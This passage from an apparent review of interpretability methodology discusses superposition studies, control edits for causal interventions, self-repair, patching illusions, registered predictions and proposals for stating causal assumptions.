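| 0.006 | 3.30 | 3.37 | 3.10 |
| 0.008 | 3.40 | 3.60 | 3.10 |

The measurement at 0.002 is consistent with all three explanations, and the one at 0.004 excludes only the last. Measuring at a third setting distinguishes the other two if the error is well below 0.07. Any rival explanation has a limited number of constants to adjust, so measuring at more settings than it has constants can exclude it even if it would match one or two values.

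The theory also implies that some things should not change. If a researcher uses a penalty to crowd together only the vectors for French words, the loss on French text should rise and the loss on English text should hardly change. If both rise, the penalty has probably harmed training more generally.

The researcher also has to change the cause itself, not only the metric. Suppose the model uses its stored vectors only to score possible next tokens. Adding the same vector to all of them can double the measured overlap, but it shifts all the scores by the same amount. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so the loss doesn't change. That result would show that mean squared overlap is a poor measure of interference, but not that interference is harmless.

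### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

Superposition concerns what a layer represents. Whether a layer can also compute more functions than it has neurons, which researchers call *computation in superposition*, is a separate question. In 2025, Braun and colleagues published a small network that seemed to do this. It had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Most inputs were 0 at any one time, and the others were random numbers between −1 and 1.

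Without superposition, a network could give each neuron one input, compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. An ignored input that is not 0 is positive half the time, and its square averages 1/3 when it is positive, so the expected squared error is 1/6. The other half of the inputs have no error, so the average is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network beat this baseline, as a network computing in superposition would.

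Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation in the network's design. A fixed random matrix first gave each input its own direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection, which is a path that bypasses the neurons, carried the inputs to the output, where the same matrix turned them back into 100 numbers. The target was ReLU(x) + x, so that the bypass would supply x and the neurons would supply ReLU(x). But random directions are not exactly at right angles, so the bypass supplied x − Mx, where M is a matrix of mostly small numbers that mixes each input into the outputs for the others. The neurons therefore had to produce

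(ReLU(x) + x) − (x − Mx) = ReLU(x) + Mx

Researchers could now change the proposed cause of the good loss. With M set to zero, the network should still beat the baseline if it computes in superposition, but should lose its advantage if the mixing is responsible.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain network directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, using values of M they chose themselves. When M was zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. When M had random entries of typical size σ, the loss fell until σ reached about 0.03 and increased beyond that. The original network was near this value, since two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03. A symmetric random M reproduced the original results almost exactly, so the embedding mattered only through the mixing it caused.

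The mixing might still have helped, but only during training, by steering the network towards a solution that computes in superposition. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and trained it further on clean labels. Its loss went straight back to the naive value.

The naive value of 0.0833 is correct only for clean labels, as they acknowledge. With σ = 0.03, a network that ignored the mixing would have extra squared error of about 100 × 0.03² × 1/3 = 0.03 per active input. The comparison at nonzero σ is therefore rough, but the result at σ = 0 doesn't depend on it.

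They then tried to build the solution by hand. The trained neurons read from and wrote to directions that lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M, so the network may work mainly on the combinations of inputs that the mixing makes most important. They factorised M into two matrices, one with no negative entries, and used these as the network's weights. This network beat the naive loss over a range of σ, and its loss followed a curve of similar shape. But its loss never got as low as the trained network's, and its weights were less sparse. The mixing seems to be the source of the advantage, but the trained network doesn't use it in quite the way this factorisation does.

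Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single runs without error bars. The exact position of the minimum near 0.03 is therefore uncertain. The evidence that the advantage disappears at zero is stronger, because the further training on clean labels produced the same result.

### A different loss and a different solution

The negative result held for the squared error, or L2 loss. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error. Heimersheim had also worked on both earlier studies.

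An example with two functions shows the reason for the change. A network might either compute one function exactly and have an error of 1 on the other, or have an error of 0.7 on each. The total squared error is 1 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, so L2 loss hardly distinguishes them. The sum of the fourth powers is 1 in the first case and 0.48 in the second, so L4 loss strongly favours spreading the error across both functions.

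Under L2 loss, the network learned the naive solution. The standard deviation of its error across the 100 functions was 0.999 times the mean, almost exactly the ratio of 1 expected if half the errors were zero and the other half were equal. Under L4 loss, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well, and the ratio fell to 0.031. Loss exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave similar results. Choosing L2 or L4 loss also greatly affected the cross-talk that Borobia and colleagues measured.

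Since the labels contained no mixing, the network could handle all 100 functions only by sharing neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that each input had a *codeword*, a set of 5 to 7 neurons that became active when the input was positive. Each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights approximately inverted the input weights, so the network could identify which input was present from the set of active neurons.

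They checked this account by taking every pair of inputs with codewords of the same length and placing the activity caused by the first on the neurons of the second. The largest output was always the one for the second input. Because the output weights matched the codewords so closely, this test could hardly have failed, and it adds little to the evidence from the weights.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran a harder test by building new networks. They reduced the account to a list of codewords and three adjustable numbers: one input weight for neurons in the codeword, another for neurons outside it, and an overall scale for the output. They then replaced the trained codewords with ones they designed, each with five neurons.

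| Codewords | L4 loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Taken from the trained network | 1.13 |
| Designed, neurons shared equally, overlap minimised | 1.12 |
| Designed, neurons chosen at random, overlap minimised | 1.36 |
| Designed, neurons shared equally, overlap left to chance | 1.67 |
| Designed, neurons chosen at random, overlap left to chance | 1.90 |

The naive solution has 28 times the trained loss on this measure. The best designed codes reached about 1.1 to 1.2 times the trained loss, so the particular codewords that training found seem to matter little. When two inputs are active at once, the neurons they share mix their signals, and reducing the overlap between codewords lowered the loss for both kinds of design. The account predicted the direction of this change but not its size.

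No designed network matched the trained one. Letting every input weight vary while keeping the codewords fixed reduced the ratio to 1.05, but nobody has fully explained the values those weights take. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a network ten times as large. It too spread its error evenly, but they did not check whether it used codewords.

The two studies are compatible, since they used different losses and both found the naive solution under L2 loss with clean labels. The original network's low loss was poor evidence that it computed in superposition, even though a similar network can be trained to do so.

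### A control fitted to scrambled labels

Almost any edit to a network changes its output a little, so an intervention needs a control edit, just as a measurement needs a null model. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the choice of control. Eftekharizadeh investigates whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on whatever caused that answer or is a plausible story made up afterwards.

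The experiment added a known cause to each multiple-choice question, a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Only 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of the models' explanations attributed the answer to the cue. But an explanation can omit the cue even if the computation that produced it used the cue, so reading the text cannot show whether the computation used it.

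Eftekharizadeh estimated how the activations change when the cue names one option instead of another, which gives a direction for each pair of options. In Llama-3.2-3B, these estimates had an R² of 0.95 on questions left out of the fit. Eftekharizadeh then erased the activations' component along this direction at the point where the model gives its answer, and measured the resulting shift in the probabilities for the first token of the explanation, on a scale where 1 is the shift from changing the cue itself.

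| Direction erased | Effect | Typical size of the edit, relative to the cue direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the cue | 0.0028 | 1 |
| Fitted to scrambled labels | 0.0017 to 0.0022 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Random, with matched geometry | −0.0010 to −0.0003 | About 1.9 |

The effect of 0.0028 was the largest in the study, though only 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the cue. It clearly exceeded the effect of the random direction in all three repetitions. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which no longer indicated which option the cue had named, produced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect. If the random direction had been the only control, the result would have looked like evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

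The random direction came from the overall spread of the activations, much of which can reflect differences between questions. A scrambled direction is a weighted sum of the same measured changes as the cue direction, each produced by swapping the option named in the cue. It therefore stays among the directions that such swaps affect, even though its labels are wrong. If editing the activations along any of those directions disturbs the explanation, the scrambled control will show it and the random one probably won't.

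Eftekharizadeh decided beforehand that a control should produce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of its uncertainty, and Llama-3.2-3B failed that test. Some of the effect may be specific to the cue, since the cue direction exceeded the scrambled one by 0.0007 to 0.0011, and the difference was statistically clear in two of the three repetitions. The controls are also not perfectly matched, because scrambling each question separately produced several times as many distinct pairs of options. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes that use of the cue is "not established", which is a weaker claim than that the explanation ignores the cue.

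The same study shows why activation patching needs a control of this kind. In Qwen3-1.7B, copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the output by 0.194. Copying them from a run whose cue named a different option moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect was therefore independent of which option the cue named, and Eftekharizadeth traced it to activations being copied to the wrong positions in the text. Once the positions were corrected, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

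### Why the sizes of edits matter

Edits along different directions can differ in size even when every direction has length 1. If a network's activations are (3, 0.5), erasing the component along the first axis changes them by 3, while erasing the component along the second changes them by 0.5. A direction could therefore look more important because erasing it changed the activations more. In Llama-3.2-3B, the edits along the cue and scrambled directions were about the same size, so that comparison is fair in this respect.

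The comparison with the controls was not fair in the fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, the only one to pass the test. Erasing the cue direction had no clear effect in this model. It passed on the other intervention, which replaces the component along the direction with its value under a different cue. That intervention had an effect of 0.00047 (interval 0.00020 to 0.00075), and the cue direction beat both controls in every repetition. But the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled directions and about twelve times as large as those along the random ones.

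A rough correction suggests that the difference in edit size matters. The scrambled directions produced 16 to 23 per cent of the cue direction's effect with edits 36 to 39 per cent as large. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, equal edits would have produced about 42 to 65 per cent of the effect, and the model would probably have failed the test. The imbalance is also hard to avoid with this intervention, because replacing a value with its counterpart under another cue makes a large edit only along directions in which the two cues differ, and the cue direction was chosen for that difference.

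Even with edits of equal size, passing the test would not show exactly what the explanation depends on. The answer to be explained stayed the same when the cue changed, so the expert agreed with it under one cue and disagreed under the other. The model might respond only to the disagreement, not to the specific option. A claim about a stated cause needs an intervention that changes that cause alone, with control edits of comparable size.

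### When other parts of the network compensate

Interventions can also make a real cause look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. When they ablated one attention layer, removing its contribution, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with damage.

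Suppose an attention head, one of the units in such a layer, adds 2 to the score of the correct token. A researcher ablates it, and the score falls by only 0.5 because later components supply the other 1.5. She might then reject a correct account that predicted a contribution of 2, while a wrong account that predicted 0.5 would match her measurement.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for individual heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of text. Many heads in later layers showed it, but the repair was imperfect. The amount of repair also varies between inputs, so a researcher can't correct for it by adding a constant. She can instead separately predict and measure the head's own contribution to the score and the change in later components after the ablation.

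Some of this recovery may come from components that serve another function. McGrath and colleagues found that late layers of neurons tend to lower the score of the most likely token. If an ablation has already reduced that score, those layers may lower it less, which would look like repair.

### Patches that open dormant pathways

An intervention can also succeed by making the network do something it never normally does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this with a network that copies its input. For an input x, the three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

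y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only unit h₃ carries the signal from the input to the output. Unit h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and unit h₂ is connected to the output but dormant (always 0).

An input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1). Patching in the component from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output we would see if the direction stored the input, even though the patch left h₃ unchanged. The output changed because the difference in h₁ between the two inputs raised h₂ from 0 to 2.

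Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying whom John gives something to. The model should answer "Mary", and earlier work had found that it relies partly on which name came first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They searched for one direction in a layer of neurons that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured the percentage by which patching reduced the gap between the two names' scores. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

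| What the patch replaced | Layer of neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it connected to later computation | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the first direction that lies in those dimensions took away most of its effect. Patching the whole layer should also have worked if the layer carried the order of the names, but it slightly favoured the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks.

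Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation can easily include a disconnected part. Their example was the direction of h₃ in the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

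This counterexample works only if the shortened vector is not rescaled. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length restores the full output of 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The copying network shows how a dormant pathway can open, but it is too simple to show whether the test can detect one.

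Wu and colleagues also doubted the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the layer of neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. They warned that a 50 per cent reduction in the gap can mean very little, for instance if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The effect here was larger. The model normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 per cent reduction in the gap leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a shift matters because several components usually contribute to the same signal.

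In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction might only produce one particular answer and would probably not work for other facts. The criticism is sound for that experiment, but it doesn't apply to the one on names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the search on names. Intervening in the residual stream changed 70 per cent of answers, while intervening in the layer of neurons changed 4 per cent. The two groups therefore agree on where the information mainly is, but disagree on what to call the weaker effect and how often it will mislead anyone.

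Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) later made the question more general in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showing that common interventions often produce activations that the network would not produce by itself. For example, if natural activations all lie within a distance of 1 from the centre of a plane, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside that range at a distance of 1.41. Such a divergence is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate hidden pathways. Grant and colleagues stress that whether it matters depends on the claim.

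In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often interventions rely on such pathways by planting some in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching them off showed which patches had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes came mostly through planted pathways when these involved unusual activity in single neurons. An optimised search such as DAS will evidently use a hidden pathway if one is available.

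The distance between a patched activation and its natural neighbours did not identify the misleading successes. On the same task, the two nearest-neighbour distance measures ranked them below the genuine successes more often than not. A better test holds every later neuron within its natural range and measures how much of the effect disappears.

When Liu and Chen applied this test to unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent on a grammar task when DAS was barred from using the genuine direction. These figures cover only pathways that push single neurons outside their natural range. When the planted pathways used ordinary values in unusual combinations, the test was unreliable in the three larger models and sometimes did worse than guessing.

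## Fixing predictions in advance and reporting assumptions

Llama-3.2-3B's result counted as a failure because Eftekharizadeh had set a limit on the control edits before the experiment. Without that limit, a researcher could have reported the same numbers as a success. In a *registered prediction*, the researcher likewise records the value she expects before making the measurement that tests it.

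Registering an analysis in advance prevents researchers from choosing one because it produces a match. Suppose a theory is false, and each reasonable analysis has a 4 per cent chance of giving a value close to the predicted exponent. A researcher who can pick from 15 independent analyses after seeing the results has a 46 per cent chance of finding a match, compared with 4 per cent if she registered one of them beforehand. This protection requires her to register the networks, the formula for the metric, the rule for excluding data and the tolerance, as well as the predicted value. Two analyses of the Chinchilla losses that differed mainly in which models they excluded gave width exponents of 0.98 and 0.87, so a registered exponent of 1 would have been a weak test without a registered exclusion rule.

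Registering a prediction does not change what the rival explanations predict. If random directions give the same value as the theory, the Bayes factor is 1 regardless of when the researcher wrote the value down. Registration also does not fix a metric that was guaranteed to match the prediction or a bug in the program.

### A forecast for width 400

Borobia and colleagues registered a forecast for small networks trained with the L4 loss about how many features can be present at once before a linear rule must fail for one of them. This limit need not be a whole number. If it is 8.04, every feature has a working linear rule when up to eight features are present, but not when nine are.

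The average limits were 4.4873 at width 50, 6.0155 at width 100 and 8.0352 at width 200. The researchers extrapolated from their results at these widths to width 400, wrote the predicted limit of 10.79 in the configuration file for the next run, and then trained ten networks. The average limit was 10.510, 2.6 per cent below the prediction.

The three earlier limits fit a power law well, since doubling the width multiplied the limit by 1.341 the first time and by 1.336 the second. The best-fitting power law is 0.868 × m^0.420, which gives 10.76 at width 400. Another formula, a + b√m, does nearly as well. If it passes through the first and last points,

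b = (8.0352 − 4.4873) / (√200 − √50) = 0.50175

a = 4.4873 − 0.50175 × √50 = 0.9394

and at width 400 it gives 0.9394 + 0.50175 × 20 = 10.97. The table adds two more formulas that pass through the same two points.

| Formula | Value at width 100 (measured 6.02) | Value at width 400 (measured 10.51) | Measured value relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 6.01 | 10.76 | −2.3% |
| a + b√m | 5.96 | 10.97 | −4.2% |
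| a + b log m | 6.26 | 9.81 | +7.1% |
| a + bm | 5.67 | 12.77 | −17.7% |

Both the power law and the square-root formula come within 5 per cent, so the successful forecast is not evidence for one over the other. It does show that the limit kept rising fairly regularly, when it could have stopped. The other two formulas miss by more, but they had already missed at width 100. A much wider network would distinguish the first two better, since their predictions differ by 9 per cent at width 1,600. However, the computation required rises steeply with width, and Borobia and colleagues do not know at what width it becomes impractical.

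The result counts against an exact power law. Resampling the 20 networks at width 200 put their average limit between 8.00 and 8.08, so a miss of 2.3 per cent is probably too large to be chance. The last doubling multiplied the limit by only 1.308. Borobia and colleagues therefore describe the result as a local rate of growth, not a law. They also note that three points are a weak basis for fitting two parameters.

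Their other caveat is that, for the registered forecast, they computed the limit over only some of each network's features, chosen because a theorem suggested they would be the hardest to read. They later checked every feature, and refitting the exact values gave the 10.76 in the table. They still treat the comparison with the registered 10.79 as primary, because they did the refit after seeing the measurement and the refit makes the forecast look better.

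The same extrapolation works at least as well for untrained codes. A power law fitted to their limits at the first three widths (3.1612, 4.4289 and 6.2377) predicts 8.75 at width 400, which is 1.7 per cent below the measured value of 8.91. Regular growth is therefore not evidence of a learned mechanism, just as closeness to the floor on cross-talk was not.

### Failed predictions and an error log

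Borobia and colleagues also registered predictions about how well a network reads its own features. In a pilot study, they expected the network's output to stay exact with more features present than any linear readout of its code could handle. The opposite happened in all five networks at the main setting, where the best linear readout was reliable with up to four features and the network with up to three.

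For the larger study, they registered a prediction that the network would tie on two measures with a well-trained linear probe on the same hidden activations. The first measure was the largest number of features at which recovery was still exact at least 95 per cent of the time, and the second was the area under the curve of exact recovery against the number of features. The prediction failed. On the first measure, the two tied at width 50, but the network led by 0.35 features at widths 100 and 200 and by 2 at width 400. On the second, the network led at every width.

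A linear probe could have matched the network, because the network's output layer is itself a linear map of those activations. When the researchers scored that map by the criterion they had used to select the probe, it beat the selected probe in all 80 of the L4 networks with a width of 100 or more, so their fitting procedure had missed a better probe.

An earlier version of the paper reported a more surprising result, which the researchers later withdrew. The first measure showed a tie at every width, while the second showed the network ahead at width 50 and the probe ahead at widths 100 and 200. The researchers treated this disagreement as the finding. However, their program chose each decision threshold from a grid of values that omitted the default of 1/2, which the search was meant to improve on. The program could therefore choose a threshold that did worse than the default, and at width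 400 the network lost up to five features as a result. After the researchers corrected the search, the two measures agreed at every width.

Registering both measures had not prevented the error, because the bug was in the program that computed them. Separate test data had not prevented it either, although the researchers had chosen every setting on validation data and confirmed that corrupting the test data left those settings unchanged.

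The paper's error log lists eight readings that were later withdrawn or corrected, and in every case the researchers had first chosen the more interesting reading. Five of the nine defects behind these errors were of the same kind as the threshold bug, in which a setting or objective was chosen because it maximised a score and nobody checked that it was the right one. Another error came from comparing networks with four features per dimension to networks with two, which led the researchers to report that training on inputs with more features present raised the limit by a third. When both groups had two features per dimension, the limit at width 200 fell from 8.04 to 7.65. Outside reviewers found the mistake, which no automatic check could have caught because the result files did not record the number of features.

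The log itself contains an error. One withdrawn claim was that the advantage of training grows with width. The gap between trained and untrained codes grew from 1.33 to 1.80 features over the first three widths, then fell to 1.60. According to the log, the ratio between them also grew over those three widths, but the ratios in the paper fall at every step. Readers can notice this error only because the numbers were published.

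### Pass marks set before the analysis

A researcher can also register a pass mark instead of a value. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four pass marks, called bars, before analysing a two-layer transformer that reads strings of brackets. At each position, the network outputs the current bracket, the nesting depth, and whether the string has been valid so far. It has 104,448 weights, few enough for McCann to describe every part in a specification and compare the network with it.

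| Bar | Pass mark | First network | Four further networks, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence between output probabilities | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three pass; the fourth has 0.00019 |
| Largest mean squared difference in weights, after alignment | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured patching effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
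| Correlation of predicted and measured ablation effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same calculation as patching |

The first network met three criteria, but McCann points out that it could not have failed them. The specification was the trained network itself, with its normalisation absorbed into the neighbouring weights, so the weights had to match. The predicted patching and ablation effects came from integrated gradients, whose attributions must add up to the measured effect, apart from numerical error in the integral.

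McCann originally planned to predict these effects by attribution patching, which multiplies a gradient by the size of the change in activations. Across five networks, the correlations between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, and the correlations rose above 0.999. The pass mark stayed at 0.99, but under the new method the predictions matched the measured effects by mathematical identity. Registering a pass mark is not enough if researchers can still change how they compute the prediction.

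McCann also used the network's own weights instead of the planned hand-written specification, and 10 million samples instead of 100 million. A milder penalty on large weights replaced the planned one, which would have made the first bar impossible to meet. McCann calls the change of penalty the project's only deviation from the plan, although the paper describes all the changes.

Only the test of output probabilities could have failed, and it did, with a divergence 1.74 times the threshold. McCann kept the threshold and traced most of the excess to the output for nesting depth, where the network divides its probability between neighbouring depths. McCann also tested a deliberately wrong model, made by averaging the output weights for neighbouring depths. Its divergence was 0.226, more than 2,000 times the threshold, so the test separates a narrow failure from a badly wrong model.

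The comparisons between networks were more informative. McCann trained four more networks from different starting weights, keeping the first network's input and output weights fixed, and aligned each with the first as closely as possible. Three of the four behaved almost exactly like the first, but all four differed from it in their weights, and the effects of its components were poor predictors of the effects of theirs. Similar behaviour was therefore not evidence that corresponding components had the same effects.

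McCann's explanation is that the networks use the same features in rotated coordinates. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another network's internal activations worse than a constant guess would. After a single rotation, fitted to one batch of activations, it did almost as well as on its own network. The same correction let the autoencoder recover 85 to 99 per cent of the variance in nine separately trained Pythia models of width 512.

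For the Pythia models, McCann also reports a close match between two numbers. The distance between the fitted rotation R and no rotation at all averaged 31.99, and theory predicts 32.00 for a random rotation. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices, which works out as

distance² = 2m − 2 × trace(R)

Any rotation with a trace of zero is therefore at a distance of √(2 × 512) = 32. For example, turning the axes in pairs by 90 degrees is not random, but it gives exactly 32. McCann also found that the fitted rotations' eigenvalues were statistically indistinguishable from those of random rotations. That is a harder test, but a matrix that moves each coordinate one place along would come very close to passing it, because its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around a circle. McCann checked separately that the fitted rotations were not close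 to any reordering of the coordinates.

None of the four criteria concerned rotation, so while failing them revealed a discrepancy, the explanation for it needed separate tests. Reconstruction is a better test than distance, because two untrained networks with independent random weights would probably also be about 32 apart.

### Stating the assumptions behind a claim

Registering a prediction in advance does not reduce the assumptions needed to infer a mechanism from a matching value. Several recent proposals call for authors to state these assumptions. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Lin and Liu (2026) propose a five-part rule. Authors should state in the abstract whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list its assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they should provide a test, an analysis of what happens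 if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it. They should also discuss how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Under this rule, "Interpretability in the Wild", which described the circuit for choosing between names in GPT-2 small, would have had to list the assumption that patching does not activate a parallel pathway. A year later, Makelov and colleagues raised the problem that patching can activate such a pathway.

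Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None of the papers tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted it. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, and three more did so in part. One person did all the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts do not estimate how common these practices are.

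In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. The table gives their raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

| Item | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the abstract makes a causal claim | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the paper discloses assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
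| Whether it contains a test that could refute the claim | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether a score takes the place of assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

The coders agreed on disclosure for 57 per cent of papers, not much better than the roughly 42 per cent expected by chance. A later recoding agreed even less with the settled codes for this item, with a kappa of 0.08. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers put a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

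Lin and Liu regard one result as secure, which is that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which could not contain such a section, so the count was almost certain to be zero. The smaller audit is better evidence on this point because it covered the main text. Lin and Liu also argue that the low agreement strengthens their case because it shows that papers do not state assumptions recognisably. But low agreement could equally mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts contain too little information.

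### Which errors each standard would catch

The other proposals guard against different mistakes.

| Standard | What it requires | Error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Registered prediction | A value, tolerance, method and data rule recorded before the measurement | Choosing the analysis that happens to match |
| Lin and Liu | A list of the assumptions behind a causal claim, with a test or possible refutation for each | Treating a high score as proof of a cause |
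| McCormick's *Position* | Assumptions that single out the mechanism, a test that separates rivals, or a report of the surviving rivals | Presenting one of several possible mechanisms as the only one |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | The questions and allowed explanations, the remaining error, uniqueness, uncertainty, null models and scope | Chance findings, poor fit, rival explanations, and measuring something other than what is claimed |
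| Hu and colleagues | Separate evidence for use, causal relevance, role and organisation, and checks on the measurement and level of description | Reading more into an experiment than it tested |
| Lee and colleagues | Claims that a test could refute, that hold across runs and data, and that predict new failures | Explanations that fit only the cases that suggested them |

The old theory that bad air causes disease illustrates the error in the third row. As McCormick recounts, foul smells predicted outbreaks and sanitation often improved health, but both findings fitted germ theory equally well. Evidence that separated smells from exposure to microbes could decide between the two theories, but more observations of smells, outbreaks and sanitation could not.

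Hu and colleagues take an example of organisation from mice that have to remember a planned movement through a short delay. Activity on both sides of a region of motor cortex predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the delay ended. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would have shown that the activity recovers, but not what restores it.

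Lee and colleagues are partly concerned with models that give the right answer for the wrong reason. Some models asked to judge whether one sentence follows from another could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two. Researchers discovered this by changing the test examples, not from the models' scores. An interpretability method could expose such a shortcut directly, but only if it finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and on different data.

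The researcher with the 51,200-item vocabulary could meet several of these standards and still be wrong. She could register a predicted mean squared overlap of 0.00195 and then measure 0.0020. Her formula would also pass a test of prediction, because it holds at other widths. Listing her assumptions would reveal that she had not tested whether overlap affects the loss, but not that random directions give the same overlap. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is the only one of these proposals that explicitly requires a comparison with null models, which would expose the problem. McCormick's standard would expose it only if she thought of random directions as a rival.

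### Objections and replies

Researchers often do not know what they are looking for when they start studying a network, and requiring them to register everything would slow them down or make them hide what they tried. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. This exemption is safe as long as researchers do not test a hypothesis on the same data that produced it. Researchers can also make discoveries when they set tests in advance. McCann arrived at the rotation hypothesis because the networks had failed criteria set before the analysis.

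Researchers can both explore and test predictions if they keep development and test data separate. For example, a researcher could explore one of the nine Pythia models, register predictions for the other eight, and only then examine them. Borobia and colleagues did much the same with network width, using three widths for development and a fourth for the test. Training all 30 networks at the fourth width, including the comparison groups, took less than two hours. Retraining a frontier language model to test one claim is impractical, so registered predictions about such models will usually have to concern another layer, task or intervention in the same model. This is a weaker test than using a new network, because the parts of a single network share its training history.

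Another objection is that thresholds are arbitrary. McCann's first network failed a threshold of 0.0001 but would have passed one of 0.0002. Reporting the measured value with the verdict reduces the problem, since readers can apply their own threshold. A better answer is to derive the tolerance from the rival formulas the test should exclude. At width 400, a tolerance of 5 per cent around the power law's 10.76 excludes logarithmic and linear growth but not the square-root formula. Separating the power law from the square-root formula requires a tolerance of about 1 per cent, and the measured 10.51 is not within that tolerance of either prediction.

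Authors can also complete a checklist without understanding it. Lin and Liu expect sections of boilerplate and want reviewers to tell real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. Their own coders disagreed about what counts as disclosure, which suggests reviewers would find this hard. Their rule also applies only to papers that use causal language, so an author could avoid it by writing "is associated with" and leaving readers to infer the cause. Hu and colleagues say researchers should revisit their principles as evidence accumulates rather than treat them as a static checklist, which is sensible but gives reviewers less to enforce.

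Requirements are harder to satisfy with boilerplate when a program can check them. After finding the threshold bug, Borobia and colleagues made their program verify that every threshold it returns does at least as well as the default on the validation data. They also added a test case that the old search fails and the new one passes, and they now record the number of features in their result files.
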